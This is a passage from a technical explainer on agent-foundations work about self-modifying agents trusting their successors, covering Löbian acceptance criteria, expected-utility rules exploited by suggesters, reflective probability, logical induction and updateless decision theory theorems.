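- for every program Y that X accepts as its successor, T proves that Y is good.

The new program takes the chocolate, and it accepts Y exactly when it finds a proof that Y is good. To show that this program is good, T has to prove that whenever the program accepts Y, T proves that Y is good. This follows from the program's definition, so the program accepts a copy of itself. It also accepts Payor's first program. If T is sound, every program in the chain takes the chocolate.

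Payor's working theory is that the first program looks for a fixed-length proof that all later proofs, however long, are trustworthy, while the second only needs to show that a proof will be available each time a new successor appears. He notes that the idea of accepting successors in this way goes back at least 13 years.

The definition closely resembles the split criterion. Its condition on chocolate is a plain statement, like the outside condition in ψ, while its condition on successors requires only provability, like the rewrite condition. In the toy world, chocolate and successors are separate questions, so it is clear which condition applies. The dam agent's order for a processor would not be labelled as an outside action or a rewrite.

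A reader objected that many predicates might fit Payor's self-referential definition, in which case a program using one would not trust a program using another. The reader then withdrew the objection, because Löb's theorem makes all these predicates provably equivalent.

Payor calls the result brittle and gives an example of a program that it wrongly rejects. This program accepts a successor Y after finding a proof that *a proof exists* that Y is good. To approve it, T would have to prove, for every Y,

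□²⌜Y is good⌝ → □⌜Y is good⌝,

which removes a layer of provability. If Y is a program that refuses the chocolate, T can prove that Y is not good, so "Y is good" is equivalent in T to 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T could prove the implication only if it also proved that T is inconsistent, and a sound T does not. Payor considers allowing any amount of nesting, but expects that this would bring its own difficulties.

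## Can one rule work for agents that use probabilities?

The dam agent cannot prove that its gauge will keep working or that it will not rain tomorrow. It can only estimate how likely these things are, so a realistic criterion of action would compare expected utilities. Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not block such an agent in the way it blocks one that acts on proof. The difficulty with probability is that one new fact can completely change an expected utility, whereas a proof stays valid when the agent learns more. If T proves b → G, then T also proves (b ∧ c) → G for any further fact c.

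### A coin that only the suggester has seen

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate the difficulty with a coin. Suppose an agent's rule is to take any action worth at least $20 on average, and doing nothing pays $0. One action pays $50 if a fair coin came up heads and $10 if it came up tails. The agent has not seen the coin, so the action is worth $30 on average and the agent may take it.

Now suppose the agent relies on a suggester, which has seen the coin and proposes the action only when the coin landed tails. Each time, the agent calculates an average of $30, which is correct given its information, so it accepts the proposal and receives $10. Over many runs, it acts half the time and earns an average of $5 a run, although it would have earned $30 a run by always taking the action.

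The agent could protect itself by treating the proposal as evidence. The action is worth $30 on average, but only $10 given that the suggester has proposed it. To calculate the $10 figure, the agent has to know how the suggester chooses its proposals. An agent that relies on proofs does not need to know this, because a valid proof is just as good when it comes from a hostile source.

A parent has the same problem with a successor. The parent may know that the successor acts only when its own calculation comes to at least $20. But if the successor has a suggester like this one, its actions can still bring in only $10 each.

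### Satisficing, maximising and swapping

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider three ways for an agent to use expected utility, and none of them satisfies them as a basic criterion.

A satisficing agent takes any action whose expected utility reaches a fixed threshold. A suggester can exploit this rule, as the coin example shows. The rule also gives the agent no reason to do better than the threshold. With a threshold of $20, a parent may build a successor that will earn exactly $20 when $1,000 is available, and the successor may do the same. Raising the threshold to $35 would keep the agent from being cheated over the coin, but the agent would then turn down the same action when it was offered honestly.

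A maximising agent takes the best of all the actions open to it. The suggester loses its influence because the agent considers every action, whether or not anyone proposes it. But no real agent can examine every action it might take, especially when its options include every program it could write. A parent that insisted on the best possible successor would have to compare it with programs nobody has thought of yet. The successor can't examine all of its own options either, so a parent that approved only true maximisers would never approve anything it could build.

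The remaining possibility is to keep a current plan and swap it for any plan that looks better. This is feasible because the agent compares only two plans at a time. Gödel machines work in roughly this way. But suppose the current plan is certain to pay $25, and the suggester proposes the coin action, which is worth $30 on average, only when the coin has landed tails. The agent then swaps and receives $10. Over heads and tails together it averages $17.50 a run, less than the $25 it would get by ignoring the suggester. Swapping can also go wrong with an honest suggester. The agent will replace the $25 plan with a $26 plan that uses up its only spare part, and a $100 plan that needs the same part may turn up an hour later.

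### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Whatever rule it uses, an agent that judges its own later decisions needs to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Paul Christiano and colleagues, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), showed how far an agent can go in this without contradicting itself. Write P(φ) for the probability that the agent assigns to a statement φ. Their reflection principle is that for every φ and all fractions a and b,

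if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The agent can know its own probabilities to any precision short of exactness. If it gives rain a probability of 0.62, it is certain that its probability for rain lies between 0.61 and 0.63, and also between 0.6199 and 0.6201.

The gap matters for a sentence such as "you assign me a probability below 0.3". If the agent gave this sentence a probability of 0.2, the reflection principle would make it certain that the probability is below 0.3. It would then be certain that the sentence is true, and would have to give it a probability of 1. If the agent gave the sentence 0.4 instead, it would be certain that the probability is above 0.3, and would have to give the sentence 0. The only consistent value is exactly 0.3, where the principle allows the agent to be unsure. The agent is then certain that its probability is extremely close to 0.3, but gives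 a probability of 0.3 that it is below 0.3 and 0.7 that it is 0.3 or higher.

Christiano and colleagues proved that a probability assignment with this property exists. No program can compute it, because it gives probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every statement the theory refutes.

An agent with these probabilities is still open to the procrastination paradox, as Fallenstein found in *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic* (2014). The probabilities have to respect every proof, but a proof is finite, and no finite number of statements like "nobody presses the button at step 1,000" contradicts "somebody presses the button at some step". So the agent can be certain that somebody will press the button, which is enough for it to keep waiting, even though it is also certain, for each particular step, that nobody presses it then.

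The reflective oracle is another tool that came out of MIRI's work on probabilistic self-reference (Demski, 2024, *Seeking Collaborators*). It lets a program look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own, so an agent can form probabilities about itself. But Demski points out that it does not satisfy the Vingean principle, because the agent can foresee its successor's actions.

### Trusting later beliefs

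*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a program, called a logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Each day it sets a price for every statement in its language, and the price serves as its probability. Hypothetical traders, each using some reasonably fast program, buy and sell at these prices. The prices must not let any trader make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the inductor kept pricing false statements of some recognisable kind at 0.8, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling them to it, so it must eventually stop.

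Among the consequences is a theorem about self-trust. Write Pₙ for the inductor's probabilities on day n, and let m be a later day, which a fast program must be able to work out from n. Then for a statement φ and a threshold p,

Pₙ(φ is true, and P_m(φ) > p) ≥ p × Pₙ(P_m(φ) > p),

apart from an error that shrinks to nothing as n grows. Both φ and p may change from day to day, as long as the inductor can produce them quickly enough.

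For example, let φ be the statement that some very remote digit of π is 7. Today the inductor gives φ a probability of about 10 per cent. Suppose it also assigns an 8 per cent chance to its probability for φ being above 90 per cent by some later day. By the theorem, it must assign a probability of at least about 7.2 per cent that this happens and the digit is also 7. Dividing 7.2 by 8 shows that, conditional on its later probability being above 90 per cent, it gives φ a probability of at least about 90 per cent now. The inductor therefore defers to its later beliefs without knowing the calculation that will lead to them.

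The full theorem replaces "P_m(φ) > p" with a graded version, which has zero weight at p and rises to full weight slightly above it. A sharp cut-off would bring back the problem with the 30 per cent sentence.

This is much closer to what the parent in the register world needed than anything a theory can prove about itself. But the theorem is about what to believe, and to choose between opening the sluice and leaving it shut, an agent has to estimate what would happen under each, including the one it will not choose. A logical inductor is good at predicting the results of what it usually does, because a trader can profit from its mistakes. If it never takes some action, as is usually the case with rewriting its own program, nothing ever shows that its estimate for that action was wrong.

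The theorem also holds only in the limit, so it gives no bound on the error on day 80, when the agent may have to decide about a new computer.

Demski mentions a limited tiling result for agents built on logical induction. At each step, the agent chooses between two actions and takes the one with the higher expected utility. It can calculate a utility for any infinite sequence of choices. In the long run, it expects no gain from handing its next k choices, for a fixed k, to a fast program that does not consult the inductor's prices.

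The last restriction is severe because the proof needs the agent to work out exactly which actions the other program would take. The result therefore doesn't cover a successor that does as much computation as the agent does.

The result also assumes that the agent expects the same utility from "acting" as from the particular action it will choose, even if another program has made its recent choices. This assumption can fail in an environment that predicts the agent's action and gives a utility of 0 for that action and 1 for the alternative. The agent learns to expect 0 from acting, but it can't tell beforehand which action it will take, so it expects ½ from each. By its own estimates, it would then do better to let something else choose.

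Replacing the fixed k with a number that grows is also difficult. Trust over k steps depends on trust at each step, and the inductor learns to satisfy these conditions one at a time. Similarly, a swimmer looking at an island that drifts away may be sure that anyone who kept swimming would reach it, yet stay on the beach because they doubt they will keep swimming.

### Choosing before the facts arrive

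Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of decisions instead of beliefs. An agent trusts a later version of itself if, given a particular set of modifications it could make to that version, it would not prefer to make any of them. The agent can therefore trust the later version without proving that its conclusions are true, as long as no available modification looks better than leaving it alone.

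Many agents fail this test, as another coin toss shows. A being called Omega, which can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once the agent has seen heads, paying only loses it $10, so an agent that updates its probabilities in the usual way refuses. Such an agent therefore has a good reason to rewrite itself before the toss so that it will pay.

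Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the reason. The agent uses the probabilities it started with to choose the response to this situation that it would have wanted to commit itself to, so it pays the $10. Its later decisions agree with its earlier ones because it keeps using the expected values from before it learned anything.

Dai's improved version of the theory, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once, meaning a response to every observation the agent might make. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. They assume what they call policy fairness, which means that a policy's expected utility depends only on how the agent ends up behaving. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another in which it only pretends to, with actions that look the same from outside. For example,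 a robot might wave a soldering iron near its circuits without touching them. The second policy directly specifies the responses the agent would have given after rewriting itself. Both policies lead to the same behavior, so by fairness they have the same expected utility.

Some assumption like this is unavoidable, since an environment could penalize every agent that doesn't modify its own program. But the result is rather limited, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge. One enormous calculation settles every choice in advance, so the agent has no later decisions to trust.

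Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time and treats its other responses as uncertain. This is consistent with the Vingean principle, but an agent using it can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose the agent must press a green or a red button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. The second time, the agent is told that this is its second press. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it pressed red before, it expects $4 from red and only $2 from green, so it presses red. It may have pressed red the first time for the same reason. An agent that does this gets $5 instead of $10, so it would gain by rewriting itself.

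Demski and colleagues first avoid this problem by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also rates each action in that policy, judged separately, at least as good as its own action. Under this assumption, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modification. They find this theorem unsatisfying too, since the agent trusts itself only because its decisions are assumed to be good.

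### Knowing the later self's best choice

The third theorem in *Understanding Trust* has the same conclusion but requires the agent to reason about its own decisions. The paper presents all these results as sketches. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned note that builds on the paper, sets out the steps behind the third theorem.

Suppose that at noon the dam agent can warn the boats downstream or stay silent. In the evening it will open the sluice fully or halfway, without being able to see whether it sent the warning. The expected utilities are as follows.

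| | Opens fully | Opens halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Warns | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Stays silent | 0.2 | 0.6 |

At noon the agent also has a third option, a rewrite r that sends the warning and fixes the evening decision at "open fully". The theorem says that the agent does not strictly prefer r to the best ordinary action. It rests on five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each rewrite fixes exactly one response other than the decision to rewrite, and it cannot force another rewrite.
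- **Fine-grained fairness.** A rewrite is worth the same as pretending to make it, given that the later response is already the one it would have imposed. So r is worth 0.9, the value of warning and then opening fully.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** Find the later action that belongs to the best pair of actions. Leaving the later self to take that action, whatever it turns out to be, is worth at least as much as naming any particular action now.
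- **Action coordination.** The later action that belongs to the best pair is also the one that looks best by itself.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent knows that its later self will take the action that looks best, so adding this as a condition does not change any expected utility.

The proof follows the same order. Fairness implies that r is worth as much as some pair of ordinary actions, so the best pair is worth at least as much as r. Faith in joint argmax implies that the agent can do at least as well as the best pair by choosing well at noon and relying on the later self to find the evening half of that pair. Coordination and knowledge of the procedure then imply that the later self will do this anyway. So some ordinary action at noon is worth at least as much as r.

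The table shows what goes wrong without coordination. Suppose the evening version thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that it warned the boats. It then values opening fully at ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.55 and opening halfway at 0.65, so it opens halfway. The agent can foresee this at noon, so it now values warning at 0.7. It still values the rewrite at 0.9, so it rewrites itself.

Faith in joint argmax is the strangest of the five. The agent must not know at noon which evening action is best, or the Vingean principle would be unnecessary. Yet it must be sure that the unknown action is worth at least as much as any it can name. *Tiling Without Omniscience* describes this as knowing the choice's value without knowing the choice, and treats it as a hidden demand that the agent know the results of all its calculations.

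### When that knowledge contains errors

A real agent may doubt that its later self will calculate correctly. Suppose the dam agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will make a mistake in the evening and open the sluice only halfway. Warning and relying on the later self is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.88. The rewrite is still worth 0.9, so the agent prefers it by 0.02.

According to *Tiling Without Omniscience*, if faith in joint argmax fails by at most ε, the agent prefers a rewrite to its best ordinary action by at most ε. The proof uses this assumption only once, and the other steps don't enlarge the error. Failures of coordination and of knowledge of the procedure add to this bound. For example, with errors of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01 in the three assumptions, the preference for a rewrite is at most 0.06.

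The note then argues that these errors average out if the agent learns. It uses a model of bounded agents by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, in which an agent tests hypotheses that each recommend an action and promise a reward. Under further conditions, the strength of the agent's preference for rewriting itself, averaged over all its decisions so far, tends to zero.

An average of this kind allows some large errors to continue indefinitely. Suppose the agent wrongly prefers a rewrite by 0.1 at its 1st, 10th, 100th and 1,000th decisions, and so on. After a million decisions, the agent has made seven such errors, which add less than one in a million to the average. That would be excellent for ordinary mistakes, but a rewrite can be permanent, and the agent might make it at decision 10.

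The further conditions are also demanding, and the note offers two versions of them. In the first, the agent's action at noon carries no information about its action in the evening, and one noon action is best whatever happens later. Warning the boats is such an action, since it has the higher value in both columns. The second version is weaker. It drops the independence and requires only that the action the agent actually takes at noon be best whatever happens later. The agent can check this itself, but it may settle into a stable arrangement that is worse than the best one available.

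The last version needs no such structure, because the agent explores. It tries every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely, and so learns what each pair is worth. It does not need to try rewrites, because by fairness each is worth the same as a pair of ordinary actions. This works if the average reward for each pair stays constant and no trial does lasting damage. At the dam, the agent would sometimes open the sluice fully without warning the boats. In the register world, it would occasionally keep writing 5 in both registers, at a cost of $1,000 each time.

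The note is anonymous and its proofs are long and compressed, so its claims that errors disappear deserve more caution than the simple bound, which a reader can check in a few lines.

### Does the same rule cover self-modification?

An agent that uses UDT 1.0 judges self-modification by the same rule as any other action. It lists its available actions, including rewriting itself, and takes the one with the highest expected utility, so it doesn't need the split criterion ψ.

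The description of the problem now sets the boundary between inside and outside. Demski and colleagues mark certain actions as self-modifying, list the responses each one changes, and assume that each is certain to work. The Botworld robot's designers would still have to decide whether installing a program in a new robot counts as self-modifying. If they decided it didn't, the robot would compare it with other actions in the usual way, but the theorem would not establish what the robot prefers.

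According to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), a later paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the separate class. Instead, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting the agent's own computation. This fits the example of the sluice that might flood the computer room. Demski calls the paper an incremental improvement.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* leaves open what happens when the successor has its own beliefs. Its proofs assume that the agents before and after the rewrite share one set of probabilities. If the dam agent builds a machine with a separate logical inductor, the two will often disagree, and the dam agent needs a way to value decisions that the successor makes with different probabilities.

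The theorems also cover a narrower case than that of the parent in the register world, which wanted to approve a successor that might be better than itself. Under fine-grained fairness, a rewrite can only commit the agent to a later response that it could have chosen anyway, so a faster search or a more reliable computer has no value of its own. When the dam agent's old computer begins to fail, the agent needs a reason to prefer one replacement to another, so a proof that it has no reason to change is of limited use.

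In the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, a commenter answering a question about the Löbian obstacle nevertheless prefers probabilistic results to the Löbian approach, because they seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. The commenter would rather prove some safety properties of the whole system, under assumptions as reasonable as possible, than have the agent prove that every action is safe. The designers should then check what happens when those assumptions are slightly false. The bound of ε provides such a check for one of the five assumptions.
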